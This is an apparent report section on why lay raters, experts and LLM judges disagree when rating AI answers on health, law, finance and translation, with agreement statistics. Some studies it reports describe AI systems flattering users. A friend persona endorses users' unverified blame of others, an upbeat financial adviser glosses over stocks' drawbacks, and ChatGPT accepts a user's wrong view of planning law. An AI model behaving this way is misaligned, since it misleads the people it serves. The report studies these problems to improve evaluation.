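If the pattern holds, average ratings of a current system will probably look reassuring. Suppose that lay and expert raters disagree only about a serious omission that affects one comparison in 20. Their win rates for the system can then differ by at most five percentage points, or four comparisons in a test with 80 questions. Ordinary disagreement between raters would easily hide a difference that small, but those four comparisons could contain the only answers in the test that might put someone in hospital.

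### Why dietitians and psychologists chose differently

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians compared the pairs of answers about diet, and ten clinical psychologists compared the pairs about mental health. Each expert chose the better answer overall, answered two narrower questions about qualities such as accuracy or clarity, and gave reasons for every choice. The researchers also recruited ten lay raters online for each field, who made the overall choice on the same pairs.

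The researchers compared each group of raters with an LLM judge, GPT-4. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current LLM judges, which later studies have tested. It is still useful as a common reference for comparing the two groups.

| Agreement with GPT-4 on the better answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| Experts | 64% | 60% |
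| Lay raters, with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |
| Experts, with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with one another, which was 75% of the time for dietitians and 72% for psychologists. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers had trained GPT-4 mostly on the preferences of lay raters, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

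Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of the 25 pairs, which suggests that the researchers combined each group's ratings into one verdict per pair. If so, the lay raters in each field agreed with GPT-4 on 20 pairs, the dietitians on 16 and the psychologists on 15. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed the result by one pair.

The table also doesn't show how often lay raters agreed with experts. In mental health, the lay raters disagreed with GPT-4 on five pairs and the psychologists on ten. Each pair has only two answers, so when both groups rejected GPT-4's choice, they chose the same answer. If the lay raters' five pairs were all among the psychologists' ten, the groups disagreed on five pairs and agreed on 80%. If none were, they disagreed on 15 and agreed on 40%. The same reasoning gives a range of 44% to 84% for diet. The experts' agreement with one another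 falls inside both ranges, so the study doesn't establish that lay raters agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed among themselves.

Some expert objections concern faults that a lay rater would need training to see. One dietitian rejected a statement that carbohydrates raise the risk of a disease, because carbohydrates alone don't necessarily do so. Another objected to an answer that presented the ketogenic diet, which replaces most carbohydrates with fat, as helpful for someone with diabetes instead of stressing its dangers. Psychologists marked down answers that recommended treatments without saying that good evidence for them was lacking.

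A psychologist also called one answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. The psychologist had seen patients arrive with a fixed and possibly wrong idea of themselves after searching online. A lay rater would notice the diagnosis but, not knowing what tends to follow from it, might welcome it as what the user wanted. A briefing could pass on that knowledge, so the planner should treat the disagreement as a missed fault.

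Other reasons concerned how much detail an answer should give. The experts generally liked short answers in plain words, and one psychologist praised a brief answer because its reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder and worry over every extra detail. GPT-4's explanations often described more detailed answers as clearer. Some experts also preferred more detail. Another psychologist chose the more thorough of two answers because it explained how cognitive behavioural therapy works, and a dietitian chose the answer that taught a client why each food was included. Lay raters may have as much to offer as psychologists in judging how much detail an anxious reader can take.

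The experts' preference for referral is harder to classify, because the published comments don't always separate concrete risks from professional self-interest. One psychologist pointed out a risk that a lay rater could miss: an answer describing a therapy for a child, without mentioning a therapist, made it seem that the parent should carry it out.

Szymanski and colleagues report no explanations from the lay raters, who made only the overall choice, so it isn't known whether any of them noticed the error about carbohydrates and preferred that answer anyway. Their high agreement with GPT-4 hints that they also liked detail, but they may have had other reasons.

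### Comfort and agreement in replies to distress

An emotional support reply can do harm even if it contains no false medical statement. Chi and colleagues worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours that such a reply may show, then sorted them into three groups based on which ones tended to occur together in 8,930 AI replies.

- **Soothe** is comfort. The reply treats the person's feelings as understandable, calms them or affirms their worth.
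- **Reframe** is a change of perspective. The reply suggests another explanation, describes the psychology behind a reaction or gently questions a moral judgment.
- **Endorse** is agreement with the person's own account. The reply confirms their view of someone's motives, takes their side on who is to blame or raises the emotional temperature.

Suppose someone writes that a friend has cancelled again and obviously doesn't care about them. A reply can soothe ("It makes sense that you feel hurt"), reframe ("Could something be going on in her life?") or endorse the person's interpretation ("They clearly don't respect you", an example from the researchers' rating guide). The last reply endorses because it states a motive as fact when nobody has heard from the friend. Soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated across the replies (correlation 0.04), so a reader can't tell from a reply's warmth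 whether it also endorses.

The replies came from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, which answered 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, first with no special instruction, then instructed to act as a close friend of the writer, and then as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored the replies.

Both personas soothed more than the default, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. The friend also endorsed more than the default (by 0.21) and reframed slightly less (by 0.08), while the therapist endorsed less (by 0.10) and reframed more (by 0.22). The friend's extra endorsement was mostly understated agreement about motives and blame. The friend did not heighten emotion any more than the therapist did, which probably made the agreement harder to spot.

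The researchers chose 30 posts with their 90 replies for human rating, deliberately including many replies that endorsed strongly. Ninety-four American adults each read one post and its three replies in random order. They marked the nine behaviours using a simplified version of the rating guide and scored each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and desirability. The two annotators from a counselling programme marked 60 of these replies without knowing which persona had produced them.

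The lay majority identified 60% of the cases in which both trained annotators had marked endorsement (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). Where both annotators had marked it absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time, a measure called specificity. Lay raters therefore missed endorsement more often than they reported it wrongly. For soothing, they caught 86% of the confirmed cases, but specificity was only 59%, so they often saw comfort in replies where the annotators had found none. For reframing, they caught 67%, with a specificity of 80%. The gap between 60% and 67% is too small to show that endorsement is uniquely hard to spot.

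The lay raters had been told what to look for, so this gap mainly reflects what they failed to notice. A likely reason is that they had only the writer's side of the story. A reader who believes that side won't notice when a reply states a guess about someone else's motives as fact. Trained counsellors learn to separate guesses from facts. Practice may also matter, since each lay rater saw three replies and each trained annotator marked 60. The study can't rule out that a short training session could narrow the gap without any clinical qualification.

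Chi and colleagues also report how closely raters agreed on the strength scores. They mostly used weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, but used an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for pairs of lay raters.

| Raters compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Two trained annotators | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
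| Lay average and trained average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max and trained average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and trained average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Individual lay raters hardly agreed with each other about endorsement, but their average agreed with the trained annotators' average as well as the annotators agreed with each other. This comparison favours the lay raters, because averaging removes individual errors and the annotators' 0.40 is for single raters. Still, it suggests that pooling several lay ratings can recover a weak signal about endorsement. Pooling won't find the cases that most lay raters miss, as the 60% shows. The LLM judges came closer to the trained average than the lay raters did, but they were following the same guide and may have shared blind spots with the system that wrote the replies.

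The lay raters found the personas about equally helpful, rating the default replies 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. The estimated gap between friend and therapist was 0.10, and the researchers had decided before collecting the data to count the two as equivalent if the gap was under half a point. Desirability ratings were also similar, at 2.77, 2.93 and 2.67 in the same order. Chi and colleagues conclude that preference ratings can hide differences in behaviour that designers would want to know about.

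The conclusion is right, but the result doesn't show whether lay raters failed to notice when replies endorsed the writer's view of causes and motives, or noticed and didn't mind. Across the full set, this endorsement was 13 percentage points more common in the friend's replies than in the therapist's. Even if raters had spotted every case and deducted a whole point for it, the average difference would have been about 0.13 points, well within the half-point margin for equivalence. A larger effect could also have fallen within the margin, since the sample that people rated contained more endorsement than the full set.

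The trained annotators also scored behaviours rather than helpfulness, so the study has no expert preferences to compare with the lay ones. The annotators might have preferred the therapist's replies, or they might have found the friend's replies helpful for someone whom others had plainly mistreated. The study also doesn't measure what happened to people who received such replies, and its lay raters read about strangers' troubles rather than their own. A planner can conclude that lay raters often overlook endorsement, but can't yet tell how much harm endorsement does or how much weight to give it.

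### Collecting ratings that show the cause

None of these teams pointed out a fault to lay raters and let them choose again, so their evidence about why lay and expert raters disagree is indirect. A planner can get better evidence by having every lay and expert rater choose the better answer, then mark any faults from a list, and then score how much each marked fault should count. In the diabetes example, the list would include "presents a risky diet as beneficial". A lay rater who leaves that box empty has missed the fault, while one who ticks it, gives it a low score and still prefers the answer disagrees with the dietitian about how much it matters.

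Raters have to make their choice before they see the list, because the list prompts them to look for faults they might never have considered. Even then, the marks will overstate how well lay people spot faults on their own, because ordinary users of an AI system have no such list.

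## What lay and expert raters disagree about in law, finance and translation

### Legal advice that people would act on

Lay readers often trusted medical advice that physicians marked down. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) examined how readily people trust legal advice. It used 18 short problems in traffic, planning and property law, based on questions from a British legal advice forum. ChatGPT answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the problems in their own field. Every participant read one answer to each problem, nine from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it.

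| Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 50 people, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 78 new people, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice, and did so again when the researchers repeated the test with new participants. The gap was small, at most half a point on a nine-point scale. It was not statistically significant among people who knew the source, but there is only weak evidence that showing the source changed it.

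Another 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of advice apart. Given one answer of each kind, they would have picked out the lawyer's 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% by guessing. Most people in the hidden-source tests therefore probably had little idea who had written which answer.

The answers also differed in style. ChatGPT's answers averaged 124 words, while the lawyers' averaged 170. ChatGPT's were also harder to read, scoring 72 against 57 on Lix, a formula that gives higher scores to longer sentences and words. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers rarely write one-paragraph advice. Lawyers, who could lose their licence or face a negligence claim, tend to give both sides of an argument, whereas ChatGPT often sounds certain. Because only one lawyer wrote the answers in each field, that person's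 writing habits could have affected the ratings.

Only lay people rated the advice in these experiments, and the researchers didn't check whether any of it was correct. The published examples suggest that it contained faults lay raters could miss. In one, somebody building a metal fence said that the council had refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT treated the refusal as proof of a breach and advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height requirements, and that material and colour matter only in special cases, such as a conservation area or a listed building. If the lawyer is right, a reader who trusted ChatGPT might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

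Each participant saw only one of the two answers, so they saw nothing that would make them doubt it. In a pairwise comparison, they would have noticed that the answers conflicted but not known which one was right. When lay raters report that two answers contradict each other on a point of fact or law, a planner should send that pair to a professional.

If ChatGPT made a mistake, it was accepting what the user believed. Language models may share lay people's assumptions about the law more generally. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), researchers gave models legal questions that an earlier team had put to both lay people and legal professionals from elite law schools. Most models' answers were closer to the lay people's. Nobody in that study rated advice, but lay raters are unlikely to question an error they would have made themselves.

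### Next steps and warnings

Lay readers may have had good reason to prefer some of ChatGPT's other answers, because they can judge which advice they could act on. In another published example, a landlord who had allowed a tenant's dog later threatened eviction under a "no pets" clause. The lawyer explained carefully how a spoken promise might change a written lease, but didn't tell the tenant what to do. ChatGPT said that the promise might count if the tenant had evidence of it, and suggested contacting a housing charity if negotiations failed.

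*Measuring What Matters*, Hagan's paper for a 2024 conference, treats practical guidance as central to a good legal answer. Her team at Stanford's Legal Design Lab, which she directs, interviewed 46 members of the public who had tried AI tools for legal help. Separately, 21 legal professionals ranked possible criteria for an answer by importance, and legal experts assessed real AI answers. Hagan concludes that a correct answer with no next step can be less useful than a slightly less precise one that tells the person what to do. Both the public and, surprisingly, the professionals gave low priority to citations of statutes and cases.

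Her findings also show where the public needs a professional. The most harmful errors concerned procedure, such as a wrong deadline or the wrong court, and a tenant who has never been to court can't spot those. Some correct answers were also dangerous because of what they left out. Many American states let tenants withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs, but a tenant who gets the procedure slightly wrong can be evicted. A rater who checks only whether the right exists would pass an answer that doesn't mention that risk.

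Warnings are more contentious. According to the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks*, lawyers and regulators routinely call it essential to tell people to consult a lawyer and to expect mistakes. Hagan found that too many warnings can discourage people from acting at all, and most people who look for legal help online have no lawyer to consult. In *Towards Human-Centred Standards for Legal Help AI*, Hagan (2024) uses the public's own accounts to balance what legal experts say the public needs. This seems justified for warnings, since lawyers stand to gain from referrals. But the public and the professionals did different tasks in Hagan's research, so it can't show how often they would disagree about the same answer.

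### When professionals prefer the AI answer

Law professors can prefer a model's legal answer to a colleague's, so lay people who prefer a model's answer aren't necessarily being fooled. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 American professors of contract law to write and answer questions like those first-year students bring to office hours. The professors then compared their colleagues' answers with answers from two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, without knowing the source, and chose the one they would rather give a student. The AI answers won about 75% of the 2,918 comparisons. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

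This result doesn't carry over directly to legal advice. A student's question about doctrine doesn't involve a client facing a missed deadline or eviction, and a professor's preference for an explanation doesn't show that a tenant could safely follow it. Length also seems to have affected the two groups differently. The professors tended to prefer longer answers, while the lay readers in Schneiders and colleagues' study preferred the set that was shorter on average. Answers that were easier to read didn't tend to get higher ratings in either study.

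The nearest thing to a paired test is from a neighbouring subject, technology-facilitated abuse, such as a partner secretly tracking someone's phone. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), experts identified the answers they considered perfect, and study participants rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. The participants' ratings differed between AI systems, but didn't differ significantly between the answers experts considered perfect and the rest. Participants also agreed poorly with one another, which could hide a real difference. They may still have rated confidence and difficulty accurately, because an answer can be easy to follow and leave out something an expert wants.

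### A cheerful financial adviser

Researchers can test whether people like a financial adviser who serves them badly, because an expert can determine in advance which investments suit a given person. For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues consulted a financial expert to create three fictional investors, one of whom wanted steady dividends from established companies. The expert scored four stocks for each investor by how many of the investor's three criteria each stock met. Participants played an investor, discussed each stock with an AI adviser, and then ranked the four by how much they wanted to invest in them.

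The researchers judged the adviser by how closely the participant's ranking matched the expert's, using Spearman's correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. For four stocks with no ties, the formula is

rho = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 10

A participant who swaps two neighbouring stocks and gets the rest right scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

In one of the two experiments, 31 participants each used two versions of the adviser. The researchers had instructed one to be extroverted and agreeable, and the other to be conscientious and reserved.

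| | Extroverted adviser | Conscientious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Match when the adviser had recorded most preferences correctly | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Would use this adviser (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.89 |
| Overall satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.58 | 5.27 |

Participants said they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although their choices after talking to it were further from the expert's. It used more positive language and tended to overlook serious drawbacks of the stocks. Seven of the 31 participants described it as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the other adviser as analytical but less confident. These descriptions were accurate, but they may not have noticed that the extroverted adviser was overlooking drawbacks.

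The evidence is limited. Of the seven ratings, only willingness to use the adviser differed significantly across all participants. The gap between 0.12 and 0.26 could be due to chance with so few people, and the researchers report no significance test for it. Both advisers also did poorly, and they ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model now well behind the leading systems.

The companion experiment raises a problem for letting lay raters judge whether an answer fits the user's aims. Giving the adviser the investor's preferences raised the match between participants' choices and the expert's ranking from 0.11 to 0.31. Participants rated the adviser's information higher, but not its understanding of their needs (5.72, against 5.76 without the preferences), probably because the needs weren't their own. They were playing a character from a story of 150 to 200 words, and some confused growth stocks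 with value stocks. When the adviser recorded the character's preferences wrongly, participants' choices ran slightly against the expert's ranking (−0.23). Real investors might catch such mistakes more easily, which is another reason to recruit raters who are in the user's position.

The design is still useful when expert time is limited. The expert scored 12 combinations of investor and stock, and the researchers used those scores to evaluate 480 conversations. This works when a professional can say beforehand what a good outcome looks like, as with a choice between investments, but it is harder for a question about a friend who keeps cancelling plans.

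### How professional translators reordered the systems

Translation gives the clearest evidence that the choice of rater can change which system ranks first. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations on the same scale. The translations came from the 2020 competition at WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation. Ten sets were English to German and ten were Chinese to English, and each group included translations written by people. Raters saw the original text beside the translation and scored each segment, usually a sentence, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

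A separate group of professionals used a more detailed method based on a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They gave no overall score. Instead they did the following for each segment:

1. They highlighted every error in the text, up to the five most severe.
2. They gave each error a category, such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or awkward style.
3. They marked it as major (a real error), minor (an imperfection) or neutral (a matter of taste).

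The researchers then scored each segment by adding up fixed penalties, so a lower score is better. A major error added 5 points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse received 25. For example, a sentence with one mistranslated word that changes the meaning, one clumsy phrase and one wrong style of quotation mark would score 5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1. Three professionals marked each segment, and the researchers averaged their scores.

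The results for Chinese to English were as follows.

| Translation | Crowd workers (0 to 6) | Professionals (0 to 6) | Professionals' error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| WeChat AI | 4.99 | 4.02 | 5.13 |
| Tencent | 5.04 | 3.99 | 5.19 |
| OPPO | 5.07 | 3.99 | 5.20 |
| THUNLP | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| DeepMind | 5.07 | 3.97 | 5.41 |
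| DiDi | 4.91 | 3.95 | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

The crowd workers ranked a machine system, THUNLP, first and one of the human translations seventh. The professionals ranked both human translations above every machine and put THUNLP seventh. Professionals who marked errors ranked the systems in the same order as professionals who gave simple scores, so the order changed because of the raters, not the method. Error marking showed a much wider gap between human and machine translations than simple scoring did.

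The crowd workers' ranking matched the professionals' far better for English to German, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94, than for Chinese to English, where it was about 0.34 (both calculated from the published scores). The lower figure is partly due to the professionals' scores for the eight Chinese to English machine systems spanning only 0.14 points, so their exact order means little. The professionals' placing of the human translations is more reliable, and the crowd got one of those badly wrong.

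In English to German, the crowd workers' clearest mistake was in ranking a human translation that linguists had deliberately paraphrased, with new wording and sentence structure. They ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations, while the professionals ranked it third, behind only the other two human translations. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers favour literal translations because they are easier to check against the original. A professional can see that a freer sentence means the same thing.

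The competition's own scores differed even more from the professionals'. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese, and placed Human B last of the nine entries they rated. Because both the raters and the task differed, the disagreement can't be attributed to the raters alone. The English to German raters were researchers and translators, so their disagreement with the professionals isn't evidence about lay people.

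Translation campaigns moved towards professional error marking. According to *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023), MQM had become a common gold standard in WMT's metrics task, which tests automatic scoring programs against human judgment. In 2022 Google supplied 11 professional translators for two language pairs, and the translation company Unbabel supplied four for a third. WMT has replaced its main rating method several times since 2006, so anyone copying its current practice will need to check the latest year's rules.

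### What lay raters could and could not judge

| Field | Hard for lay raters to see | What lay raters could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Whether the law is as the answer states it, and whether the user's own account of it is right | Whether they could act on the advice |
| Finance | Drawbacks that the adviser left out | The adviser's manner, and how much information it gave |
| Translation | Subtle changes of meaning, and freer wording that is still correct | Which system was worst, and most of the English to German order |

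In law and finance, the lay raters lacked a fact that might have changed their ratings. A short note could have told them that fences of a certain height need no permission, or listed a company's debts. In translation, the crowd workers had the original text on the screen and still missed faults, so they lacked the skill to spot them. A briefing will probably help more with legal and financial answers than with translations.

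Professional raters are still needed as systems improve. In medicine, lay and expert ratings seemed to converge as answers got better. Freitag and colleagues warn that crude ratings can be useful when translations are poor, but that raters' noise and bias can hide the differences between systems as quality rises. Both can be true, because raters can agree that every system is good and still be unable to tell which is best. On the 0 to 6 scale, the crowd workers' scores for the ten English to German translations spanned 0.46 points, while the professionals' spanned 1.84.

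The choice of rater therefore depends on what the ranking is for. Crowd workers and professionals agreed on the worst entry in both language pairs, so a buyer who only wants to drop the weakest one may be able to rely on lay ratings. A buyer choosing between the leading systems, or checking a claim that a system matches professionals, should have professionals score a shared sample on the same scale as the lay raters. If the two groups rank the leaders differently, and the difference is larger than the noise in the scores, the professionals' ranking should decide, at least on the qualities that lay raters can't judge.

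## How far professionals agree with one another

Professionals can settle which of two leading systems is better only if they broadly agree among themselves. How often they agree is also the standard for judging a lay rater or an LLM judge. Suppose a lay rater picks the same answer as a dietitian in 64% of comparisons, and a second dietitian does so in only 73%. The lay rater is then 9 percentage points short of the professional standard, rather than 36. Before faulting a lay rater or an LLM judge for disagreeing with experts, a planner should have at least two experts rate the same items independently and work out how often they agree.

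Doctors disagree about diagnoses as well as about AI answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75% concordance overall and 48% on borderline cases. In trials of the current American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, kappa for major depression was only 0.28, although the clinicians had structured criteria to follow.

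### Yes-or-no judgments on medical answers

HealthBench is a public dataset for testing medical AI systems. Physicians read a conversation and an AI answer to it, then marked whether the answer met a criterion, for example on referring an emergency or asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked about 77% of criteria "met", so they would agree on roughly 65% of cases by chance alone. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.37.

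The researchers then examined whether the variation in the labels came from strict physicians or from criteria that were harder to meet. A statistical model attributed 2.4% of the variation to the physician's identity and 15.8% to the criterion, leaving 81.8% unexplained by either. Replacing a few harsh graders would therefore have done little to reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, the share of split cases fell by 0.06 percentage points.

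The 81.8% includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement between physicians. For example, both physicians may agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't. The published rates imply that disagreement over the same case accounts for about 60% of all the variation, so some 20 of the 82 points are probably differences that both physicians saw. The rest has two sources. A physician may have a stable view of a case that her colleague doesn't share, or she might mark the same case differently next week. The data can't separate the two because no physician graded a case twice. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reread borderline biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

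The clearest clue to why physicians disagree comes from a subset of 8,526 cases. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted the questions in these cases by type of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians split on 28% of questions with missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of questions without uncertainty. The odds of a split, which are the chance of a split divided by the chance of agreement, are 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15, giving an odds ratio of 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference, with an odds ratio of 1.01. Physicians may find it easy to agree that an answer should admit what medicine doesn't know. When the user hasn't mentioned her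 age or her other medicines, each physician has to make assumptions about them, and those assumptions may differ.

Missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so fixing it would leave most disagreements in place. It is still one of the few causes a planner can address. She can add the missing facts to the question, but then the test no longer shows how a system handles a message without them, which is what GPT-5.5's postpartum plan did badly. If that matters, she can leave the message unchanged and tell raters how a good answer should handle the missing facts, such as by asking a question or giving advice for each possibility.

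Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases experts would disagree on, using the length of the answer, the wording of the criterion and similar features, but did only slightly better than guessing. A planner therefore can't send only the contentious cases to a second expert, because she won't know which they are until two experts have rated them.

### Other panels and other qualities

Agreement was a little higher in *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark. Two groups of physicians separately marked the same 82,500 criteria on answers from 11 AI systems. Macro F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across systems. Each group marked about half the criteria "met", so random marking would score about 0.5. The first group had 80 residents, who are still in specialist training, and 10 attending physicians, while all 45 members of the second group were attending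 physicians or more senior. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from experience, but *ClinConsensus* does not report agreement within each group, which would show how much.

The ClinConsensus physicians tended to disagree about answers that were plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. One physician accepts the implication, and another wants it stated. A planner can settle this in advance by specifying in the criterion whether an implication counts, and it shouldn't count for a warning that a patient has to act on.

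Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan and had two physicians independently grade an AI answer to nearly all of them. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, slightly less often than the HealthBench physicians did, but their kappa was higher, at 0.51, because their verdicts were more evenly divided between "met" and "not met". In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged most of the answers from two small models incorrect, so their raw agreement was high and their kappa lower. Planners should therefore compare panels on both raw agreement and kappa.

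An evaluator needs to measure agreement on her own questions, because agreement varies with the material. Physicians in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) agreed 77% of the time on one set of cases and 88% on another.

Agreement also depends on which quality is being rated. Three maternal health professionals who rated an AI assistant for *MATRI* (2026) agreed moderately on whether its answers were correct (weighted kappa 0.45), less on whether they suited local conditions (0.37), and hardly at all on how well they communicated (0.14). These figures are rough, because some pairs of raters had only 18 answers in common, and just eight for the ratings of local conditions. The results support leaving clarity and tone to lay raters, since professionals have no shared standard for them. Tone isn't always hard to agree on, though. The two trained annotators in Chi and colleagues'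 study, using a guide that described the behaviour, agreed well on whether a reply soothed but much less on whether it endorsed.

Blankson (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, surveyed 52 physicians in several regions. Each ranked three answers to each of three patients' questions, without knowing that GPT-4 had written one, Meta AI another and a doctor on Reddit the third. They placed GPT-4's answer above the doctor's in 78% of rankings. The doctors' answers came last in every region and at every level of experience, so physicians may share a broad preference. The survey can't show whether a physician from one region could replace one from another, because nearly half the sample worked in North America, only one physician worked in Europe, and Blankson did not calculate agreement between raters.

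### Psychiatrists with different philosophies

Disagreement is harder to deal with when each expert has a considered reason for it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 AI replies to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other conditions. After spending 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising, the psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which system had written it.

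The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest for "boundaries", meaning how clear the reply was about the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of the replies a 2 on this factor, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A scored 4.

In interviews afterwards, Expert C, a psychiatrist, said a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert C considered this reminder essential because users differ so much in the help they have around them. Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In general, Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, while Expert C looked for awareness of the user's culture. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted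 a safe but cold reply as a failure if it made someone close the chat.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold legitimate but incompatible clinical philosophies, which more training on the scale would not reconcile. The boundaries scores support this conclusion, but the scale added to the disagreement by combining two things that anyone can check. If the psychiatrists had marked "says that it is an AI and not a professional" and "recommends professional help" separately, Experts A and C might have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about whether the reminder is necessary, but a developer could have treated that as a policy question.

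The low correlations also make the psychiatrists seem to disagree more than they did. An intraclass correlation falls when the answers are similar in quality, because there is less real variation for raters to detect. The psychiatrists' average scores lay between 3.6 and 4.2, and individual scores were typically about half a point from the panel's average. Jafari and colleagues stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. But in their figures, disagreement was as large for replies about hallucinations as for those about suicide, and 0.14 of a point smaller for attention deficit disorder, the least disputed topic.

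The study had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, so it can't separate the effect of a philosophy from one person's habits. The psychiatrists also explained their ratings only after finishing them, and people's accounts of their own judgment aren't always reliable. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested such accounts by trying to make a small language model reproduce the scores that nine experts from industry and language research had given to business proposals. Adding an expert's own statement of criteria to a description of their background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. The method may have been too weak to use the extra text, and these experts also wrote their criteria after scoring. Even so, a planner shouldn't assume that experts who state the same standard apply it in the same way, or that their stated standard explains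 their scores.

### A model with a hidden right answer

An agreement rate doesn't show how often the experts are right. A simple model can connect the two. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, which nobody can see, and that each expert picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between two experts = p² + (1 − p)²

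Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Szymanski and colleagues found agreement of about 73% among dietitians and psychologists. At 73% agreement, the probability p that each expert is right is (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 0.84, so even a perfect rater would agree with a single expert on only 84% of items.

Now take another rater, such as a lay person or an LLM judge, who is right with probability q. This rater agrees with a single expert when both are right or both are wrong:

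agreement with one expert = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a rater agrees with experts 64% of the time and an expert is right with probability p = 0.84, then on this model the rater is right with probability q = (0.64 − 0.16) / (0.84 − 0.16), or about 0.71. This assumes that the 64% is agreement with single experts. If it were agreement with the majority verdict of five experts, q would be about 0.65, because the majority is right more often than any one of its members.

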